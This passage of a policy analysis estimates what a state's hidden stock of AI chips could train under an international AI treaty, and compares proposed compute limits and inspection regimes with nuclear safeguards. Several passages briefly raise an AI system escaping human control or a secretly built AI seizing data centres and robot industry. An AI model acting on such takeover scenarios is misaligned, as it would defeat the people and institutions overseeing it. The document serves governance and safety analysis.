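The table shows how much computation four stocks, spanning most of the published estimates, could do in a year, using the conversion formula at 40 percent utilisation. It compares each total with the training of Grok 4, the largest training run on public record, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows when OpenAI was using a similar number of chips for all its work, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

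| Hidden stock (H100e) | FLOP in one year | Compared with Grok 4 | OpenAI's nearest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | a quarter | none listed |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.5 times | 103,000 (end of 2023) |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 13 times | 386,000 (end of 2024) |
| 1.5 million | 1.9 × 10^28 | 38 times | 1.74 million (end of 2025) |

A state with 100,000 hidden H100e would have about as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4. With 1.5 million, it would have nearly as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

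Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and may no longer be the largest run. Developers often keep the compute behind their newest models secret, so Epoch AI has to infer it from test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If frontier runs have kept growing about fivefold a year, the largest of late 2026 use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which 400,000 H100e could match in a year. But growth isn't steady. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, probably because market pressure left it too little time for a larger run.

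### How much would go into one model

No developer puts a whole year's compute into a single training run. Developers first run many smaller experiments to choose the data, model design and training settings. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on why: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Developers also use compute to generate training data and to run finished models.

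According to OpenAI's figures, the company used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and the other half for research and training. Research and training took a larger share in 2024, and most of that compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

A covert project would not need compute to serve customers, but it would still need some for experiments, and the state would want to use the models once they were trained. If the project put a fifth of its compute into the final training run, 100,000 H100e would give that run about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, or half the training compute of Grok 4. A stock of 10,000 would give it 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the training compute of GPT-4.

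The project could run fewer experiments and put the compute into a larger training run, but the result might disappoint. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in method that other companies had found through experiments.

### Algorithmic efficiency

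Better training methods let the same chips produce a better model. Researchers express this as effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × g^t

Here g is the factor by which methods improve in a year, and t is the number of years since the starting date. If g is 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now will produce as good a model as 9 × 10^26 FLOP would today.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows how much less compute a newer model can need to match an older one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and performed no better. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which also leaves out the company's experiments. If it is right, a hidden stock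 equivalent to 10,000 H100s could repeat the training run in about twelve days.

Estimates of g vary widely because researchers measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale and calculates how quickly the training compute needed for a given score has fallen. The rate is faster when only the models with the best algorithms of their time are included. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates. The main one tracks the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, and the other three concern training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over about a decade, far below an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range from a 2024 study.

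| Source | g (gain per year) | Range | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.3 | not given | 5 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | 6 (2.3–57) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | not given | 2–6 | 4–36 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6 | not given | 36 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 9 | 3–40 | 81 (9–1,600) |

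Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100e today and waits two years before using them for a year-long run. At Tadepalli's central rate, the run would be equivalent to 7.9 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, compared with 1.3 × 10^27 if it started today. Across Tadepalli's range, the figure runs from 2.9 × 10^27 to 7.2 × 10^28, so the uncertainty about g is as large as the uncertainty about how many chips a state could hide.

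Some of the hidden chips would also fail over time. If between a sixth and a third of them failed each year, 44 to 69 percent would still work after two years, and the central figure would fall to between 3.5 and 5.5 × 10^27. That is still about three or four times what the full stock could do today. At the rates in the table, methods improve faster than chips fail, so the stock's effective compute would grow. It would shrink only if g fell below about 1.2 to 1.5.

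Improving methods also affect how long a training run should last. A run is committed to the methods it starts with, so a project that waits can use better ones but has less time to train before its deadline. Epoch AI found that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and estimated the longest worthwhile run from trends in algorithms, chips and budgets. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips can't wait for better chips or more money, so only the trend in algorithms matters. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, the best length is 1/ln(g) years, which is about thirteen months if g is 2.5 and under seven months if g is 6. A year-long run is therefore a reasonable assumption for a covert project.

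### Why a small project might fall far behind

One reader of AI 2040 calculated that the scenario's covert project, with its 500,000 H100e, would reach the level of top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. Without a deal, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in about 2031. The reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do the one year of work that remained when the deal began.

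One of the plan's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project would have very little of it. In early 2029, about half of the scenario's 200 million H100e are used for AI research and development, and the covert project would have one chip for every 200 of those. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that the group estimates a state that hid 1.5 percent of its compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

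The effective-compute formula gives a rough check on that estimate. If a project has a fixed number of chips, the time it needs to make up a shortfall through better methods alone is

years = ln(shortfall) / ln(g)

How far behind the covert project would be depends on whose compute it has to match. The 200-to-1 ratio compares it with all AI research in the world, but no single developer has that much compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so the largest had perhaps a tenth. A developer that had a tenth of 200 million H100e and used half of it for research would have 10 million H100e for research, or twenty times the covert stock.

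| Gain per year (g) | Years to make up a 200-fold shortfall | Years to make up a 20-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |

These times cover only reaching the level the leaders had when the deal began, and the project would still have to go beyond it. They also leave out chip failures. If a sixth of the chips failed each year, the times in the top row would rise to 24 and 13 years. If a third failed each year, the project would never catch up at that rate.

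A delay of more than a decade is therefore plausible if an agreement slows algorithmic progress to around 1.5-fold a year, but less plausible if algorithms keep improving as quickly as they have. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the parties would try to slow this progress by steering companies towards larger training runs and away from new algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't take back a leaked algorithm (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*).

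An agreement that restricted research directly might slow progress about as much. MIRI's post on cheating gives a gut estimate that if the 500 leading researchers stopped work, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of their present rate. If methods now improve threefold a year, a third of that rate on a log scale is about 1.4-fold a year. That would roughly offset the loss of chips, so a hidden stock would gain little from year to year.

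### Leaked methods and stolen models

Critics of the AI 2040 argument point out that a covert project would not have to make its own discoveries, because the plan itself would give it many. Under the plan's rule of "total research transparency", nearly everything an AI researcher could see would be public, including training code, model designs and experimental results. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works for the AI evaluator METR, welcomes this because outsiders could then check how companies train their models, but acknowledges that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

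According to the plan, algorithms would leak, but some advances are hard to copy, such as large collections of practice tasks, software designed around particular chips, and methods that work well only in very large runs.

The evidence on that last group is mixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most past gains depended on scale. At the compute budget it uses for 2023, the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7. Improvements that helped equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6, so a laboratory with a few dozen chips would have gained much less than a large company. But the paper's budget for 2023 was 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and 10,000 H100e could do nearly 10,000 times that much in a year. A state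 with even a small hidden stock could get the full benefit of these methods. Nobody knows whether the next important methods will help only in runs of 10^28 FLOP or more.

A state could also start from a finished model. It could steal one, copy one from its own companies, or download one such as Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, whose developers published the weights. Stealing a model of Grok 4's size would save a project with 100,000 H100e about five months of training. The project could then improve the model with further training, which has usually taken much less compute than the original run, although developers now use more compute for this stage than they used to.

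AI 2040's transparency rule would keep weights secret, even from the researchers who work on the models. This would protect models made after the deal, but not those a state had already taken.

A state could also use a stolen model without training it further. At the end of 2025, OpenAI served around a billion users with roughly 870,000 H100e. At that rate, 100,000 H100e could serve more than 100 million people. A government would more likely run far fewer agents, each using more compute than an ordinary user, for research, intelligence work or cyberattacks.

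### How much compute a new idea needs

A covert project that could not copy the methods it needed would have to develop its own. MIRI's post on cheating cites evidence that this may take few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations that developers used to train Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Barnett, who works at MIRI, estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

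According to MIRI's post, researchers developed about two-thirds of the innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds with less than 10^22 FLOP. They could have developed half on 8 H100s. A quarter needed negligible FLOP because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training among chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

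Developing the transformer took little compute. Training all the models in the original 2017 paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A stock of 10,000 H100e could repeat those experiments in about ten seconds.

Barnett acknowledges several gaps in the study. It counts only the experiments in the published papers, and researchers may have used far more compute on ideas that failed. It mostly leaves out later tests of whether an innovation still works in a large model, which MIRI's post also raises as a reason for caution. It doesn't count the earlier research each innovation built on. The sample comes from open models, so it misses methods that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept private. The study also excludes further training after the main run, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Some papers did not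 report enough about their hardware for an estimate.

The study also gives every innovation equal weight, although the transformer mattered far more than most others. Barnett suggests measuring how much compute each one saved.

These omissions mostly make research appear to have used less compute than it did. But researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett therefore treats the figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

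The omission of failed experiments and large-scale tests matters less for a state than for a small laboratory. If including them increased the compute required a hundredfold, an innovation with 10^22 FLOP of published experiments would require 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100e could perform in about three days.

The compute needed for each innovation is rising, though. Among innovations that needed a meaningful number of FLOP, the total FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about twofold a year. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. With the same hundredfold allowance, a stock of 10,000 H100e could then support about one innovation a year, and a stock of 100,000 about a dozen. A small covert project would then depend much more on copying from others.

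### AI systems as research staff

A project with few chips might make up for the shortage by using AI systems to do research. Tadepalli asks whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without new chips or human researchers. A covert project that inspectors have cut off from new supplies would be in much the same position.

In Tadepalli's model, AI has to improve in both *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, and *efficiency*, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. The project gets stuck on the tasks that still need people if only efficiency improves, and has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks if only capability does.

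Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, and if capability also rises fast enough. The logarithm of efficiency has been growing by 0.92 a year, and that of research staff by 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, just above the 1 that the model requires. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, well above 1. When Tadepalli allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency grows. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

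Neither condition includes the number of chips, so if a company with millions of chips could set off this kind of acceleration, a covert project with 100,000 could too, though it would take longer.

But the model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for their experiments and for training new models, which AI 2040 expects to hold a covert project back. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how far extra research labour can make up for scarce compute range from not at all to quite easily. If extra labour can't compensate, a thousand brilliant AI researchers in a secret data centre would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

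The timing of an agreement therefore matters. One AI 2040 author thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI systems had taken over most AI research, because a state could then hide its researchers, which would be AI systems running on the hidden chips.

### When being behind matters

The two sides also disagree about whether a covert project has to keep up with its rivals. According to Hamamoto, the world in AI 2040 has 60 billion H100e by 2034. A hidden stock of 1.5 million would then be 1/40,000 of the world's compute, compared with 1/133 in early 2029. A government that wanted to win a war or dominate the world economy would gain little from this stock, because its rivals would have far better models and many more copies of them.

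The hidden chips would be no weaker than before, and better methods would have made them more useful. Some dangers depend on what the state can do with those chips, however far ahead other projects are. A model that can help design a biological weapon can still do so when better models exist elsewhere, although those models might help other governments prepare a defence. An AI system could also escape human control even if the project that built it was behind all the others.

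How much rank matters also depends on the agreement. If declared projects keep advancing under supervision, as in AI 2040, a project with 100,000 H100e stays far behind them. If everyone else has stopped, as MIRI proposes, the same project could soon have the most capable model in the world. A halt therefore makes the same amount of hidden compute more valuable, but it also leaves the project with fewer new methods to copy.

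One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement extended the absolute view by comparing chips with human brains. The reader estimated that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100, so 1.5 million H100e would have the raw computing power of 1.5 million brains. Nobody knows how to use that computing power as efficiently as a brain uses its own. One of the plan's authors replied that the comparison supports limiting algorithms, since they spread to covert projects in a way that chips don't.

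If absolute capability is what matters, we need to know when a hidden stock could produce a dangerous model. Suppose training one would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. This number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. A state with 1.5 million H100e could train the model in about six months. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 each year and no chips failed, a state with 100,000 H100e would have to wait a little over two years before it could train the model within a year, and a state with 10,000 would have to wait nearly five.

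Alexander is concerned with much smaller amounts of hardware. He argues that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, no agreement can work without trust, because anyone might be hiding a few of them. For a cluster of 16 H100e, the same calculation gives a wait of about 12 years, or 27 if methods improved only 1.5-fold a year.

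## Where should a treaty set its limits?

A treaty needs a compute threshold that separates the training runs it forbids from those it allows. Published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because they rest on different estimates of how large a model must be before it is dangerous. Negotiators also have to consider how low a limit inspectors could enforce against a state with hidden chips.

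### The limits proposed so far

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give exact limits. MIRI's draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) is the strictest of the four. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit ten times higher. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would both allow runs of up to 10^27 FLOP.

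| Proposal | Runs banned above | Runs supervised above | Clusters banned above | Clusters supervised above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | not given | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not given | not given | not given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e |

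"Supervised" means monitoring in MIRI's draft and licensing in the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre. Those two proposals state their cluster limits in FLOP per second, and the table converts them to H100e, counting each H100e as 10^15 FLOP per second.

Scher and colleagues set their training limit at 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. The limit is about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train, so it would have banned models that companies were already releasing. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. The weights of many of these models are public, and no treaty could stop people from using them. The draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

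The 16-chip limit is a compromise between safety and practicality. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites of 100,000 chips easily and sites of 10,000 with little more trouble. They say it is unclear how easily inspectors could find sites of 1,000, and think finding sites below 100 may be quite difficult. They would still consider lowering the limit to 8 chips if the danger required it.

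A limit in FLOP also needs a counting rule, because a developer could claim that a faster 8-bit operation counts as only half a 16-bit one. MIRI's draft closes this loophole by using the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that verifying a model's total training FLOP is not enough to guard against covert development, because the total is weak evidence of whether the developer followed more specific rules.

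### How long a hidden cluster would need

The table shows how long a single hidden cluster would take to reach each limit, running without interruption at 40 percent utilisation.

| Limit | 16 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
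| 10^27 FLOP | 5,000 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Their times are shorter than those in the table because they assume 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation, which is two and a half times as fast. An evader who trained this efficiently could shorten all the times in the table by the same factor.

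Inspectors could not enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP by looking for buildings. A site of 10,000 H100e is about the smallest that satellites find reliably when nobody disguises it, and it could pass the limit in three days. A site of 1,000 H100e, whose cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's, would need a month. A MIRI researcher guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring. At the top of that range, the hidden chips could pass the limit in 83 minutes.

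The alternative is to account for the chips themselves. If inspectors want to be sure that no hidden run can reach a limit within a given time, the hidden stock must stay below

largest tolerable stock = limit ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × time in seconds)

For one year, this gives about 79 H100e for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 790 for 10^25 and 79,000 for 10^27. If the world had 50 million H100e, inspectors could miss about one chip in 630,000 under the strictest limit and about one in 630 under the loosest.

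No register could be complete enough for the strictest limit if a major power were determined to cheat. But chip accounting, unlike searching for small buildings, improves with effort. Scher and Thiergart point out that the simplest version needs no new technology. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

A low limit is still useful when a state could secretly exceed it. An inspector who finds an unregistered cluster above MIRI's 16-chip threshold doesn't have to prove what the cluster was computing. The limit also binds companies, universities and smaller states that have no secret data centres, and it prevents declared projects from producing larger models that a covert project could steal. However, it doesn't reduce the number of chips a state has already hidden, which determines what the state can train.

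Under the two looser proposals, a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10,000 H100e would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at Aguirre's limit would take 290 days. A lower limit on cluster speed gives other governments more time to react if an owner starts a forbidden run in a declared data centre, unless the owner can link several clusters together.

### Enforcement breaking points

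Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops working its *enforcement breaking point*. They look for this point in each of the inspectors' three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden.

The first task, monitoring chips, has no obvious limit below which it would fail. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, so a lower limit doesn't make any one chip harder to monitor, although it covers more owners and costs more. If monitoring leaves doubts, inspectors can have power cut to the whole facility.

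Tracking new chips also works at any limit, as long as advanced production stays in a few factories. Secret factories become more feasible as the limit falls, because less advanced chips would then be enough to violate it. But a chip factory is larger than the data centre it would supply, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become impossible for inspectors to find before secret factories do.

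Finding hidden chips is therefore the part of verification that fails, missing undisguised sites of up to about 10,000 H100e and disguised ones of up to perhaps 100,000. These figures measure a site's computing capacity, whereas most treaty limits apply to the total compute used in a training run. Converting between them requires assuming how long the chips run. In a year, 10,000 H100e can perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 can perform 1.3 × 10^27.

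A search for buildings could thus support a limit of around 10^26 FLOP if states did not disguise their sites, but if they did, it could not guarantee even the 10^27 limit for a full year. Every published limit, including the loosest, depends to some extent on chip accounting.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, because progress may be harder there than on the other two tasks.

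### Why a limit has to fall

A fixed limit gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same models out of reach, a treaty would have to lower its limit at the same rate, and the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink just as fast.

The next table starts with a limit of 10^27 FLOP. It shows the largest stock of compute a state could hide without being able, within a year, to train a model as good as the best one the limit allowed on the day of signing.

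| Years after signing | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79,000 H100e | 79,000 H100e |
| 2 | 8,800 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| 4 | 980 H100e | 21,000 H100e |
| 6 | 110 H100e | 11,000 H100e |

At the faster rate, the tolerable stock falls below roughly 10,000 H100e, the limit of satellite detection, in less than two years. At the slower rate, which is roughly what a research ban might achieve, it takes about six years, and chip failures might shrink a hidden stock about as fast as the tolerable stock falls. This is why MIRI's plan relies heavily on restricting research.

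The compute needed for training sometimes falls suddenly, which an average rate of progress doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a treaty could make a safe limit unsafe with little warning, particularly if the discoverers kept it secret.

Someone must also have the authority to lower the limit. In MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council running the treaty approved it. The United States and China, the council's founding members, would each have a veto, so either could keep a limit too high. If a treaty instead lowered the limit automatically each year unless both governments voted to keep it, a government that wanted to wait would need the other's agreement.

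### Low limits and restricted research

MIRI's strategy is to stop almost everyone from training large models and to slow the research that would make small training runs dangerous. Owners could keep running existing models on monitored chips, and factories could keep making chips, though the draft would let the council cap production.

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because their main fear is an AI system that escapes human control. They therefore think a hidden stock can be dangerous even if it is a small fraction of the world's compute.

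They acknowledge that the plan gives up useful AI and the United States' lead, and creates powers that governments could abuse. It also requires states to police ideas. One reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a version in which American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories and keep important discoveries secret. Another reader objected that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could secretly run it on hidden chips. The first reader agreed that this would be very bad, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery of such an algorithm.

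### More declared compute

AI 2040 takes nearly the opposite approach. The two governments jointly raise the permitted level of AI capability and let declared compute grow so much that any hidden stock becomes a tiny share of the total.

Part of the case for letting AI keep improving under a treaty is political. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that a deal to hold AI back for fifty years would probably collapse before then. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A deal that gives both sides steadily better AI gives them a reason to stay in it, and it is meant to finish its work within a decade or two.

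The main objection is that the plan makes secret cheating less rewarding but would make open cheating much faster. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because the rules keep it away from the most dangerous research, but owners could redirect it quickly if those rules broke down. If China held a tenth of the scenario's 200 million H100e, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 35 hours by openly using its declared chips, compared with 290 days using a covert cluster of 100,000 H100e.

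Several safeguards could slow an open breakout. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's clusters, though each would have to trust that its rival could not trigger the switches in an ordinary crisis. They also mention chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences, and data centres in third countries that could seize them. MIRI's draft also requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which a departing state would give up or destroy its chips, but a state that intended to race might ignore this.

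The AI Futures Project accepts that limiting compute instead of algorithms would address Davidson's concern, and thinks it would be easier to enforce. A contributor to the scenario prefers such a plan, in which governments restrict the supply of chips and let research continue. The contributor thinks that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. That estimate depends on scarce compute slowing research a great deal. If methods kept improving at close to their present rate, a small hidden cluster could become dangerous well before that period ended.

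### Dismantling chip production

A third option is to destroy most AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that later decided to break the agreement would have to rebuild the industry, which Scher and colleagues think might take a decade or more, and other governments would see it happening. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips, because they think monitoring is feasible and don't think the extra time is clearly worth losing the chips.

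Destroying declared chips makes each hidden chip matter more. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e would be 0.2 percent of a world total of 50 million. If governments destroyed 99 percent of the declared chips, the same stock would be about a sixth of what remained and could be the largest collection anywhere.

An AI 2040 author illustrates the danger with a hypothetical scenario. By 2040, the world has adjusted to life without advanced chips, and talks about restarting AI have stalled. Meanwhile, a covert project that has been working since 2030 has improved its methods by a factor of 10 or 100 and is a few years from automating AI research. The author doesn't think the outcome is obvious.

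Chip failures make the story less alarming. At the failure rates used earlier, only 1,700 to 16,000 of 100,000 chips would still work after ten years. The better methods in the story might do little more than make up for this six- to 58-fold drop in computing power. A state that had also hidden spare parts or a working factory would be in a much stronger position.

A reader who favours dismantling also argues that in AI 2040's world, a secretly built AI could take over some of the huge declared data centres and use an existing robot industry. In a world without those, it would have to start by building factories and robots, which other countries would notice and might bomb. This is a good argument against fears of military conquest, but it is weaker for biological weapons, because a model could help make one without robots or more chips.

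The choice among the three strategies therefore depends on which failure governments fear most. More declared compute is the best protection against a rival that pulls ahead in secret, while dismantling works best against one that openly abandons the treaty. More declared compute offers little protection against a model that is dangerous no matter what anyone else has, so governments that fear this most would need low limits and slow research.

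### A supervised project for comparison

All of these choices rely on guesses about what hidden chips could achieve. Governments could test some of these guesses by giving a supervised team roughly the chips, staff and published methods that a covert project might have, and seeing how capable its models became. If the team made faster progress than expected, the treaty's limits would have to come down.

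The closest provision in MIRI's draft is a system of technical reviews. The treaty's technical body could evaluate models that developers had trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to change the limits. Each year, the results would show how much capability developers could get from a given number of FLOP, including any gains made despite the research ban.

The reviews would cover only small models, though. 1,000 H100e can complete a legal run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, but 100,000 hidden H100e could do more than a thousand times as much computation in a year. The supervised team would have to exceed the limit itself to imitate a project of that size. The draft could allow this, because it makes exceptions above 10^24 FLOP for work such as safety evaluations.

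MIRI's own arguments give reasons to doubt that a full-scale test would be wise. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained, and that the world needs to stop before a dangerous model exists. If a test produced a dangerous model, it would create what the treaty was meant to prevent. Thieves might then steal the model's weights, which could let a covert project skip the training altogether.

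The results could also be misleading, because a hidden team might succeed where a supervised team had failed. The hidden team might have better researchers or a secret method, and would feel less need to be careful. A supervised team's failure is therefore only weak evidence that the limits are safe, although a strong result would be good evidence that they are not.

A series of smaller tests would avoid most of the danger. Each year, supervised teams could train models at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP with the best methods available, and governments could extrapolate from the trend. Extrapolation would miss abilities that appear only in larger models and methods that work only at large scale. But it would still give negotiators a better estimate than historical averages of how fast better methods were weakening their limits.

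### Starting from the danger: the significant quantity

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much material within about a month if it could go almost directly into a weapon, and within a year if it first needs enrichment or time in a reactor.

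The equivalent for AI would be the number of chips that could train a dangerous model before inspectors noticed they were missing. A treaty could therefore tolerate more missing chips if its inspectors were faster. For a dangerous model that takes 10^28 FLOP to train (again an invented figure), the significant quantity would be about 260,000 H100e if inspectors needed three years to discover a diversion, 790,000 if they needed one year, and 9.6 million if they needed a month.

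This approach is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and that amount falls by a factor of three every year. Physicists can calculate roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, and critics have long argued that 8 kilograms is too high a threshold because a skilled designer could manage with less.

In nuclear accounting, as in counting chips, a small percentage error in a large total can exceed the dangerous amount. A large reprocessing plant, for example, can separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its operators measure that to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

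The IAEA responded by adding other ways to check that material stays where it should be, rather than by raising the significant quantity to what its measurements could detect. Nuclear sites around the world have more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Seals would work better for chips than for liquids in a reprocessing plant, because each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number.

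### Starting from what inspectors can detect: the 1963 test ban

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in early 1963 about on-site inspections for a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the place where the ground had shaken. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

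According to Daley, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and more inspections also meant more opportunities for spying. No technical expert had derived either number. The two sides also differed on other points and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

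An AI treaty could similarly ban only the runs that inspectors were confident they could detect. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version, in which states declare every site above 100,000 H100e within ten days and every site above 10,000 within the following thirty. The requirements would expand as inspectors became able to check smaller sites. But states would have longer to hide chips that the rules did not yet cover.

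Exempting what inspectors can't detect is riskier for an AI treaty than it was for the nuclear test ban. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground tests, and it survived even though the United States and the Soviet Union continued them. If an AI treaty exempted small training runs, researchers could use them to discover methods that made later small runs dangerous, and the exemption would gradually defeat the treaty's purpose.

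Negotiators would again argue over the number of inspections. MIRI's draft allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. Suppose foreign analysts had a list of 100 suspicious buildings, one of which held a secret data centre. Inspectors who visited twenty at random would have a 20 percent chance of finding it in the first year, compared with 7 percent for seven visits and 3 percent for three. If better intelligence cut the list to ten buildings, three visits would give them a 30 percent chance.

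A more serious difficulty is that the draft requires the council to approve visits by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Other governments might treat a veto as an admission of guilt, but the inspection would not take place. A treaty meant to catch violations by those two countries would need inspections that neither could block. For example, it could let each country demand a small number of inspections every year without the other's consent.

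Daley argues that better verification may not settle such disputes. Access that reassures one side exposes the other's secrets, and AI that improves inspectors' analysis also lets them infer more from the same access. If a government limits access for this reason, more uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use it to demand still more checks.

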